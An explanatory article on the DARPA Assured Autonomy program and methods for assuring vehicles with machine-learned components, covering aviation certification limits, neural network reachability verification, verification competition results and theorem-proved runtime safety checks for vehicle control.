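# The DARPA Assured Autonomy program and the safety of vehicles with machine-learned components

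## What the program set out to do and who took part

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that funds early, risky technology. DARPA announced it in August 2017, and the work ran from 2018 to 2022. The program aimed to produce safety evidence for vehicles that steer, brake or navigate with the help of trained neural networks, and to let engineers keep that evidence up to date while the vehicles operate. More than a dozen companies and universities developed the methods. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army research centre supplied the aircraft, underwater vehicle and off-road truck for testing them.

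### Two braking systems

Sandeep Neema, a computer scientist in DARPA's Information Innovation Office, managed the program in its first years. Neema (2017) compared two braking systems in *Assured Autonomy* to explain the problem to prospective bidders. One is a manual brake-by-wire system, in which the driver presses a pedal, a sensor measures how far it has moved, software calculates a braking force, and actuators apply it. Engineers can specify in advance what the software must do for every pedal position and then check that it does so. Neema classed this as a system whose safety they can assure.

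The other car brakes automatically to avoid a collision. It uses a camera in place of the driver's eyes, a trained neural network to detect obstacles in the image, and an adaptive controller that learns how the car responds to its commands. Neema classed this as a system whose safety they cannot assure.

The two cars may have identical actuators and wheels, but two parts of the second car get their behaviour from data. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the program's official web page, calls such a part a learning-enabled component, meaning that its behaviour comes from "background knowledge" acquired through a "learning process". The definition is deliberately broad and covers a classifier trained on labelled images, a control policy learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and a model of a vehicle's dynamics fitted to recorded data. A learning-enabled cyber-physical system is a physical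 machine run by software with at least one such component.

A network's error can cause harm only when the vehicle acts on it. Suppose the braking network misses a pedestrian in one camera frame out of fifty. If the misses are scattered, the network detects the pedestrian in the next frame and the car still stops. If they are consecutive, the car may travel for a second or two without braking, even though the network's average accuracy is the same. Safety therefore depends on the closed loop, the whole cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing again, and can't be established by testing the component alone. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), a paper the program funded, expects aviation to need assurance for both the component and the closed loop.

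### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for software. The main standard, DO-178C, grades software from level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the principle behind the standard is that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, to make sure that all code has a purpose and every requirement is addressed.

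A neural network has lines of code too, but very few of them, and they reveal little. One layer of a typical network computes

y = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the input (pixel values, for instance), W and b are tables of numbers called weights and biases, and the maximum replaces every negative entry with zero. The output y becomes the input of the next layer. A programmer wrote the formula. A training algorithm set the numbers, and it is the numbers that decide whether the network takes a shape for a pedestrian or a shadow. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to match individual weights to functions of the system. They conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C.

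Code coverage also fails as a check on the formula above. Under DO-178C, developers measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised, because an untouched branch points to a missing test or an unrequested function. This is useful for a program with many branches, but the formula runs from start to finish on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. Developers could therefore meet the objective while learning almost nothing about W.

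If developers treated a network's weights as data, like a configuration table, DO-178C's provision for parameter files would require them to verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues judge this practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

A more basic problem with testing against requirements is that nobody can write the requirement for many perception tasks. An engineer can specify a stopping distance in metres but not, pixel by pixel, what counts as a pedestrian, which is usually why a network is trained in the first place. Neema wrote "Data is the specification!" on a slide in *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), the record of a panel held that January by ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. If the training images include no pedestrians at dusk, the specification omits that case, and so do test images from the same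 collection.

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network trained during development, with its weights then frozen, can still satisfy the standard at level D, one step above "no safety effect". They treat the trained model as a set of low-level requirements. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D, so the traceability problem arises only at higher levels. A network that steers an aircraft or brakes a car would be hard to place at level D unless something else in the vehicle contained its failures.

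One could also count accidents without examining the inside of the system. In announcing the program, DARPA (2017) called this approach "equivalent levels of safety". It involves measuring the accident rate of vehicles with human operators, then running physical trials until they show that the autonomous vehicle is at least as safe. Neema's slides cite a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for an estimate that such trials would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the need for driving, but DARPA thought it offered very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences. A driving record also describes the version of the software that did the driving, so it may not apply if the software changes.

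Machine-learned components that change during operation pose a problem separate from the opacity of their weights. According to DARPA, existing assurance methods assume that a system stops learning once it is deployed. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker that led one of the teams, similarly writes on the program's Assured Autonomy Tools Portal that developers seeking civil certification are expected to specify and verify correct behaviour completely before operation, and that military procurement refers to the civil process.

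Standards have been slow to catch up. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on the problem since 2019. Its draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to level C. The committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, in September, the European regulator had yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI rules for aviation.

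### Evidence with conditions attached

DARPA kept the established form of the assurance case but changed its contents. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim, such as "the vehicle is safe", to the evidence for it. For manual brakes, the top claim might be that the car stops when the driver presses the pedal. Narrower claims about the sensor, the software and the actuators support it, and test reports and proofs support those claims. According to Neema, the best existing practice adds mathematical models of the system, which engineers can verify formally and test in simulation. The strength of the resulting assurance depends on the quality of the models and the test coverage, and it applies only to systems that do not learn and that work in well-understood surroundings.

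Neema proposed a second type of evidence for learning-enabled systems, conditional evidence (marked E′ on the slides), which holds only while stated assumptions hold. Something therefore has to check those assumptions while the system is operating. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018), which announced one team's entry into the program, gives an example. A proof that a car will not skid off the road or hit the car in front depends on assumptions about friction and the condition of the tyres. While they are true, the system's behaviour is "mathematically guaranteed". A runtime monitor, software that runs alongside the controller, helps to track whether they are still true.

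Braking distance shows how much a safety proof can depend on such an assumption. A car braking as hard as its tyres allow stops in about v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity. At 20 metres per second, that is 29 metres on dry asphalt, with μ at 0.7, and 204 metres on ice, with μ at 0.1. A controller proved safe for dry asphalt is therefore dangerous on ice, even though the proof is correct. Engineers can try to estimate friction. For a vision network, the assumption is often that new images resemble the training images, and it is much less clear how to measure that.

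DARPA calls the whole arrangement continual assurance. Engineers give the assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it in operation as the system and its environment change. The slides are somewhat inconsistent about how strong the assurance was meant to be. Neema's stated goal was "to guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments", but a footnote on the same slide defines assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", which is much weaker than a guarantee.

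### From the call for proposals to the last phase

Neema presented the slides on 15 August 2017 in Arlington, Virginia, at a proposers' day, a briefing for organisations that might bid. DARPA (2017) capped registration at 175 people. The public announcement came on 16 August. HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a procurement record, dates the formal solicitation to 18 August and the deadline for proposals to 19 October. Bidders could first submit an abstract by 6 September, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017).

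HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, held one of the contracts. HigherGov's record of it, *FA875018C0092*, shows 34 offers and a start date of 1 May 2018. Neema's schedule ran from that month to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. Teams were to build prototype tools in the first phase, make them work on larger problems in the second, and mature and integrate them in the third, with a demonstration at the end of each. HRL's contract was due to end in May 2022 but was extended to September 2024. The program had a new lead by 9 May 2022, when DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, named William Martin as project lead.

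### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and laid down what each would deliver to the others.

The vehicle owners made up the program area called integration and experimentation platforms. They started first because the other teams needed something to analyse. They supplied design models, simulators and unclassified test problems, and later the vehicles themselves.

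Before a system ran, teams in design for assurance modelled it, tried to prove properties of it, and searched for inputs that would make it misbehave. Much of their evidence held only under certain conditions. They gave the evidence to the builders of assurance cases and the conditions to the teams in assurance monitoring and control, who wrote software to check those conditions on the moving vehicle. The monitoring and control teams also developed learning algorithms that stay within safety limits during training, and detectors for distribution shift, the drift of operating conditions away from the training data.

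The dynamic assurance teams combined the evidence into an assurance case and built tools to re-evaluate it during operation. They were also meant to guide the design and monitoring teams. The finished case and the monitors then went back to the platform owners for installation and trial.

Neema illustrated the scheme with an imaginary autonomous ship that has to trail an evasive vessel without breaking the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The ship would learn to recognise other vessels in the first phase, tactics by reinforcement learning in the second, and the dynamics of both ships in the third. Each phase would have a new assurance case, and the numerical targets would rise from phase to phase. The program ended up with three platforms, one more than Neema had expected, and none was a surface ship.

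### The teams and their vehicles

Neema's contribution to the January 2021 panel included a map of who did what, on slides dated 2020. The table rearranges it by role.

| Technical area | Role | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Design for assurance | Formal verification | Collins with Stanford; Vanderbilt; Pennsylvania; HRL with Carnegie Mellon; Imperial College |
| Design for assurance | Simulation and test generation | Berkeley; Vanderbilt; Collins with Minnesota |
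| Design for assurance | Construction of monitors | Collins with Kestrel Institute; Vanderbilt; DOLL; Galois |
| Monitoring and control | Monitoring in operation | Vanderbilt; Berkeley; Pennsylvania |
| Monitoring and control | Resilience and recovery | DOLL; Galois; Collins |
| Dynamic assurance | Assurance cases | SGT (later KBR); Vanderbilt; Collins; Pennsylvania |
| Platforms | Vehicles and test problems | Boeing (air); Northrop Grumman (underwater); Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center with HRL (land) |

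Vanderbilt, where Neema was also a professor, and Collins appear in all three areas that developed methods. Some partners are missing from the map. The software company Galois lists Purdue, Oregon State, Rice and the University of Texas at Austin as its research partners on its project page, *Assured Learning*.

The 2017 rules barred platform owners from also developing assurance methods, which would have kept the trial hosts separate from the tool developers. The separation was looser for land vehicles, since HRL is listed both with the Army centre under platforms and among the teams that wrote proofs.

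DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report on the first phase, describes how the teams were grouped. Berkeley, Collins and SGT worked with Boeing on taxiing, in which an aircraft has to follow the centreline by camera and avoid obstacles on the runway. According to Inside Defense, Boeing's test equipment included a modified Cessna and ground-based testbeds. HRL and the Army centre used a Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle, which had to keep to a planned path and steer around obstacles. Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor without a map of the area.

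DARPA wanted the methods to remain useful after these machines were gone, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) offers the resulting software for commercial and defence use. It has categories for formal verification, simulation and testing, monitoring, recovery and assurance cases, and the evidence from the program falls into similar groups. Proofs cover every input or state within a stated range, provided their assumptions hold. Searches in simulation can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Statistical detectors estimate whether an input is unlike the training data. Engineers tested backup controllers by running them with deliberately defective networks. Trials on real vehicles combined several methods over a small number of runs. Assurance cases explain how these results relate to a claim of safety, and some include a confidence estimate that is updated as new data arrive.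 Official reports and outside assessments cover the program as a whole.

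## Proofs about neural networks and the controllers built from them

Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania, and Collins with Stanford worked on proofs about neural networks. Some proofs concern a network alone, and others concern a network steering a vehicle. Unlike tests, the proofs also cover inputs that nobody tries.

### From input sets to output sets

To prove something about a trained network, engineers first choose a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings within certain limits. An algorithm passes the whole set through the network, layer by layer, to find the set of outputs that the network can produce. The engineers then check whether this output set touches a forbidden region, for example steering angles that would take a car off the road. Karsai, in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, a set of slides on Vanderbilt's project, defines the reachable set of a network F for an input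 set X as

Y = { F(x) : x in X }.

If Y and the forbidden region have no point in common, the property holds for every x in X.

Finding Y exactly often takes too much computation, so many tools compute a larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If the larger set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, Y doesn't either, and the proof is valid. If it does overlap, the tool has to return "unknown", because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network can never produce.

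A very small network shows the difference. It has one input x, between -1 and 1, and two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is the sum of the two units' values. Suppose engineers want to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation finds an interval for each unit. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two units depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

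An exact analysis splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum is x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs -x, so the sum is -x. The output lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

Splitting also makes exact analysis computationally demanding. Every ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so N of them can produce up to 2^N. Fifty such units could mean more than a quadrillion cases. Many combinations of active and inactive units turn out to be impossible (the small network has four combinations, but only two matter), though nobody can count on that in a large network.

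### Star sets and ImageStars

Vanderbilt's tool NNV, short for Neural Network Verification, uses a description of sets that keeps track of shared inputs. A star set has a centre c, some direction vectors v1 to vm, and a list of linear inequalities that limit how far one can move along each direction:

x = c + α1v1 + ... + αmvm, where Cα ≤ d.

A layer's weighted sum, Wx + b, is easy to apply to such a set, and the result is exact. The centre c becomes Wc + b, each direction vi becomes Wvi, and the inequalities stay the same.

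ReLU is harder. NNV can split the star in two and add an inequality to each half, as in the exact analysis above. Alternatively, it can keep a single star and replace the ReLU's output with a new variable β. If the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then β must satisfy

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, and β ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

These three inequalities form a triangle around the bent graph of ReLU. In the small network, l is -1 and u is 1, so the upper limits for the two hidden units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2. Because the limits still depend on x, the x terms cancel when the limits are added, and the sum is always 1. This proves that the output stays below 1.5 without any splitting. The result is still an over-approximation, since it allows an output of 1 at x = 0, where the network outputs 0. In a deep network, impossible values like this one enter the next layer, where the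 triangles add more.

The NNV tool also supports zonotopes, a simpler kind of set in which each coefficient varies independently between fixed limits. *NNV* (2020), the paper that introduced the tool, describes them as very fast but much less precise than stars, so they mostly suit very small input sets.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) replaces the vectors with images to handle image networks. For a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels in which one pixel may be up to 2 units brighter or darker, the ImageStar has the original image as its centre and a single direction, an image that is zero everywhere except at that pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and computes weighted sums, so NNV can apply it to the centre and the direction images separately and still get an exact result. Max pooling, which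 keeps only the largest value in each small block of pixels, requires splitting the ImageStar or adding a variable, because which pixel is largest may depend on α.

NNV spends most of its computing time finding out which units need this treatment. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the exact range of every value in a layer of 224 by 224 by 32 would take about 10 hours, at a hundredth of a second for each small optimisation problem. NNV therefore computes rough ranges first and solves the exact problem only for values that those ranges leave in doubt.

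The extra precision let Tran and colleagues verify more images. They trained three networks to recognise handwritten digits, then checked whether darkening the brightest pixels could change the answer. For the medium-sized network at the hardest setting, they used ImageStars to prove that the answer would not change for 88 of 100 images, compared with 38 for a competing method they had re-implemented in NNV.

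### A proof for a network with 138 million parameters

Vanderbilt's best-known result concerns VGG16, a network with 16 layers and 138 million parameters that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The team asked whether a small attack using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) could change the network's answer. FGSM looks for the direction in which changing each pixel would most increase the network's error. The input set consisted of versions of the original image with these changes added, scaled by a factor of at most 2 × 10^-8.

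Karsai reports that NNV, running on one processor core, took 518 seconds to compute the output set of eight ImageStars and another 56 seconds to check it. The check showed that the network was robust.

The network was remarkably large for an exact description of its outputs, but the set of inputs was tiny. The noise pattern was fixed and only a could vary, so all the images lay on one short line in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If the values in the noise pattern are at most 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than 0.00000002. The smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record is about 0.004, some 200,000 times larger, so an 8-bit file could not store any image in the set except the original.

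The published experiments used a different attack, DeepFool, on 20 photographs of bell peppers. DeepFool produces an altered image that the network misclassifies. Tran and colleagues took images 96 to 98% of the way from the original to the altered one and let them vary slightly along the same line. They proved VGG16 robust for 85% of the photographs and the larger VGG19 for 95 to 100%.

In a separate comparison on one image of a pepper, they moved VGG19's input 98% of the way to the altered image. The exact method found pictures that the network classified as a strawberry. The over-approximation could only return "unknown", because an over-approximation can prove that a property holds but can't establish by itself that one fails.

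Tran and colleagues believed that all methods, including theirs, scale to large networks only for small input sets. With larger sets, exact analysis splits into too many cases, and over-approximation becomes imprecise and runs out of memory. They calculated that 100 splits in VGG19's first ReLU layer would already produce a set that takes about 2.4 gigabytes to store.

### Searching for a counterexample with Marabou

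Stanford's Marabou approaches the same problem from the other end. It looks for an input that breaks the property, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Engineers write the network, the input limits and the forbidden output as one list of constraints. For the small network above, the list would be:

-1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(-x), y = h1 + h2, y ≥ 1.5.

Each ReLU is either active, passing on its input, or inactive, giving zero. Once the solver fixes the state of each ReLU, only linear constraints remain, which standard methods can solve. Here y = x when x ≥ 0 and y = -x when x ≤ 0. In either case y can't reach 1.5, so there is no solution and the property holds. If the forbidden outputs started at 0.9 instead, the solver could return x = 0.95 as a counterexample, which engineers could check by running the network on it. On larger networks, the solver tries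 to rule out whole groups of cases at once before splitting further.

Collins used Marabou to examine a network that Boeing had trained to steer an aircraft away from others and that was later used in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins engineer, describes two findings. Marabou confirmed that, as Collins had expected, the network turns its own aircraft away from the other in every situation where both fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. Unexpectedly, the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which Cofer classed as unintended behaviour.

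The second result is probably more useful. Simulations sample a limited number of encounters and can easily miss a defect at the edge of the range. A counterexample also gives engineers a specific situation to train on or guard against. However, a failure to turn at one moment does not prove that the aircraft would collide. Earlier turns might keep it out of that position, or a later turn might come in time. To find out whether it would collide, engineers have to analyse the network and the aircraft together.

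### Adding the vehicle

A closed-loop analysis alternates between the network and the vehicle. It starts with a set of possible vehicle states, such as positions, speeds and headings. The first calculation finds every command that the network could give in those states. The second uses equations of motion to find every state that the vehicle could reach under those commands before the network's next decision. The new set of states becomes the input for the next round. If none of the sets, including those between decisions, touches an unsafe state such as a collision, the vehicle is safe for as long as the analysis runs. Karsai describes this as checking a fixed number of control periods, so the proof says nothing about the period after the last one. (A quicker version that leaves out the network can run on board, to check its commands as they arrive.)

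Errors in this process compound. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre to either side of a line, and at each step the controller moves it back by half its distance from the line. The true distance halves every time. An analysis that keeps only intervals has a position between -1 and 1 and a correction between -0.5 and 0.5, so it computes a new position between -1.5 and 1.5. It has allowed a vehicle on the far right to receive the correction meant for one on the far left. After five steps, the computed limit is 7.6 metres, while the true one is 3 centimetres.

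A star set avoids the error in this example because it describes the position and the correction with the same α. Real vehicles have nonlinear equations of motion, so each step needs an approximation, and the triangles around the network's ReLUs are approximations too. Both can add states to the set that the vehicle could never reach. The next step starts from those states as well, and eventually the set may include an unsafe state that the vehicle could never reach. Engineers can get tighter sets by dividing the initial states into small pieces and analysing each one separately, but this takes longer.

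Collision avoidance is a good test because the networks are small. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its turn advice in very large tables. Researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the tables in less memory. Each has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs, one for each piece of turn advice. The networks became a standard benchmark for proofs about single decisions. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* extended the benchmark to closed loop, using the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude and the logic that switches between them. Using star sets in two tools, it proved the aircraft safe in all ten scenarios, despite uncertainty about the aircraft's starting position.

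Another result from the program shows why both kinds of analysis are necessary. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) examined similar networks for small aircraft. The networks were not always robust: a slight change in the input could change the advice. Yet in closed loop, the aircraft never reached a collision. Engineers who looked only at the networks might have rejected a system that was safe in the model. Looking only at robustness could also lead them to accept an unsafe system, since a network that gives the same bad advice for all nearby inputs is robust.

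### Verisig and the racing car

Pennsylvania's tool Verisig handles the network and the vehicle with the same mathematics. It applies to networks that use a smooth function in place of ReLU, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z). The trick is to treat each unit as something that changes over time. Let g(t) = σ(tz), where z is the unit's input. Then g starts at 1/2 when t = 0, reaches σ(z) when t = 1, and obeys the equation

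dg/dt = z g(1 - g).

Running this equation for one unit of artificial time therefore computes the output of a layer. The system then jumps to the next layer's weighted sums and repeats the process. A system that combines continuous change with sudden jumps is called a hybrid system. Engineers already had tools to analyse these, because digitally controlled cars and aircraft are hybrid systems too. Verisig combines the network's equations with the vehicle's and analyses them together using one of these tools, Flow*. Verisig's developers also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether a state is reachable. For deeper networks, their proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory.

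Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested Verisig on the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car drove through a hallway with right-angle turns and steered using lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. A neural network with two hidden layers took these distances as input and gave a steering angle between -15 and 15 degrees. The throttle was constant, which gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. They set out to prove that, from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide, the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn.

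Verisig could manage about 40 lidar rays, while a full scan has 1,081. Of 12 networks with 21 rays, it verified seven, gave no result for four after ten hours on small pieces of the starting strip, and crashed on one. With 41 rays, it handled the smaller of two networks after the team cut the strip into 100 pieces. Each piece took more than three hours on average, and two had not finished after 24 hours. Verisig could not verify either network with 61 rays.

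The network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time, so a faster method for networks alone would have helped very little. Most of the remaining time was spent calculating where the rays hit the walls. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls depending on the car's exact position, so the analysis has to follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also a problem, because a tiny change in heading makes a large difference to the measured distance.

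The team then drove the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions, with ten runs for each 21-ray network. Shiny surfaces can deflect a laser ray, so the lidar fails to detect a wall. The team covered most of these surfaces for one set of runs and left them uncovered for the other. The table totals the results by how finely the team had to divide the starting strip.

| Result of verification | Networks | Safe runs, shiny surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
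|---|---|---|---|
| Verified with pieces of 0.5 cm | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified only with pieces of 0.2 cm | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour when the shiny surfaces were covered, but their figures only partly support this. Most runs were safe, but the unverified networks did about as well as the verified ones, with 90% of runs safe compared with 91%. The crashes in the covered hallway came from lidar faults that the team had not managed to eliminate and that the model used in the proof did not include.

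In the unchanged hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs. The proof was correct, but its assumption about the sensor was false. The size of the pieces used in the proof was a better guide to a network's robustness than whether the network had been verified. Networks that needed a finer division were more sensitive to small changes in their inputs and performed much worse when rays were missing. This is only a hint, since there were only two such networks and both came from the same training algorithm. By removing five rays near the corner in simulation, the team could reproduce the crashes, but it could not train a network that avoided them.

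### Progress since the program

Developers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

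α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It carries linear upper and lower limits through the network, much like the triangles above, and adjusts their slopes to make the limits as tight as possible. It splits ReLUs into cases only when the limits are still too loose, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

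| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins) | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
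| Traffic signs, weights of +1 or -1 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained for robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The VGG16 problems are harder than Vanderbilt's original one in at least one respect. Some allow only one pixel to change, but others allow all 150,528 to change independently, so the images no longer lie on a line. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 in less than 30 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes. NNV, which came fifth in the main track, entered but solved none of them. Proofs about single decisions by ACAS Xu have become routine. Some of the original proofs took days, whereas α,β-CROWN needed less than 2.5 seconds for each of the first 14 in the 2026 list.

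The verifier Vibecheck came second. Two developers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

Verification of vision networks has also progressed, but often on reduced versions of them. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The YOLO detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. For the taxiing problems, researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values for variation in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs apply to images that the generator can produce, which may differ from those a real camera would produce.

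*NNV3* (2026) introduces a new version of Vanderbilt's tool that also handles networks for video and graphs, as well as errors in a network's weights. The competition includes some controllers together with models of the systems they control, but those systems have only two to six state variables. The competition's results don't suggest that anyone can now verify the racing car with all 1,081 rays.

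Proof tools have bugs. In the main track in 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Some false proofs may go unnoticed, because the judges count a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, taking little more than a second on each, while the overall winner reported 123. The designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

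Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, and different machines may round in a different order. An output that is just within the limit in the proof can therefore fall outside it on the vehicle.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. They show that the network gives the same answer for every image close to a particular one, but not that the answer is right. In a benchmark, someone has already labelled the original image, so if the network's answer matches the label, the proof shows that it is also right for the images close to it. Images from the road have no labels, and a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may make the same mistake on every similar image.

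The proofs also apply only to the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. A vehicle's next camera frame will almost never lie in one of them, because every pixel changes when the vehicle moves. One set of 100 problems in the 2026 competition covers camera movement for indoor robots, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of them, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Rain, dusk and a dirty lens change an image much more, and those changes are harder to describe with inequalities.

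Robustness can be proved over larger neighbourhoods, but the classifiers are less accurate. One of the 2026 classifiers was trained to be robust when every pixel may change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. It correctly classified 57% of test images, which were 32 by 32 pixels and in ten classes, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35%. A braking system with 57% accuracy would be of little use, even with a proof of robustness.

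Cofer therefore saw the best prospects in networks with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. He thought formal methods could help support approval of these networks even at level A, the strictest level for aviation software. He explicitly excluded images, partly because vision networks are large and partly because it is difficult to write down what they should do.

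## Machine-checked proofs of vehicle control and the Army ground vehicle test

Proving things about large networks is difficult, so HRL Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University instead proved which commands are safe for the vehicle. A small program checks each command before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any unsafe command with a safe one. The network can be any size and can make mistakes, as long as the check is correct.

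### A proof about stopping distance

Suppose a car is driving at speed v straight towards an obstacle a distance d away. Braking reduces the speed by b every second. The controller makes a new decision at least once every T seconds. To keep the example simple, it can only hold the speed or brake.

Braking to a stop takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2b). If the controller holds the speed, the car may travel another vT before the next decision. It may therefore hold the speed only if

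d > vT + v²/(2b).

At 10 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared and a decision every tenth of a second, the car needs 1 metre for the delay and 10 metres for braking. It must brake once the obstacle is within 11 metres.

To prove that this rule prevents collisions, engineers describe the controller and the car's motion in a single hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations.

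| Part | Hybrid program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| hold | ?(d > vT + v²/(2b)); a := 0 | If there is enough room, set the acceleration to zero |
| brake | a := -b | Brake (always allowed) |
| drive | t := 0; {d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T, v ≥ 0} | Move for at most T seconds, without reversing |
| car | ((hold ∪ brake); drive)* | Choose either option, drive, and repeat any number of times |

The claim to prove, for any positive b and T, is

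d > v²/(2b) → [car] d > 0.

In words, if the car starts with enough room to stop, it will not have reached the obstacle after any possible run of the program.

The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is d > v²/(2b), which means the car still has room to stop. While the car brakes, d and the braking distance v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so the margin between them stays the same. While the car holds its speed, d shrinks by at most vT, and the test in the first row ensures that more than v²/(2b) remains. Both options preserve the invariant, so the car never hits the obstacle, however many decisions the controller makes.

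The closed-loop analyses by Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania covered a fixed number of control periods, whereas this proof has no time limit. The proof also holds however the controller chooses between holding and braking when both are allowed, so a neural network could make that choice. But somebody has to find the invariant, and Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) note in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* that reachability analysis is usually more automatic.

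KeYmaera X, Carnegie Mellon's theorem prover, checks such proofs step by step. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *KeYmaera X*, only errors in a core of about 2,000 lines of code could make a false theorem look true. A mistake elsewhere in the program might stop it from finding a proof but shouldn't make it accept a wrong one. This is an advantage over the network verifiers that gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition, although KeYmaera X also relies on separate solvers for arithmetic.

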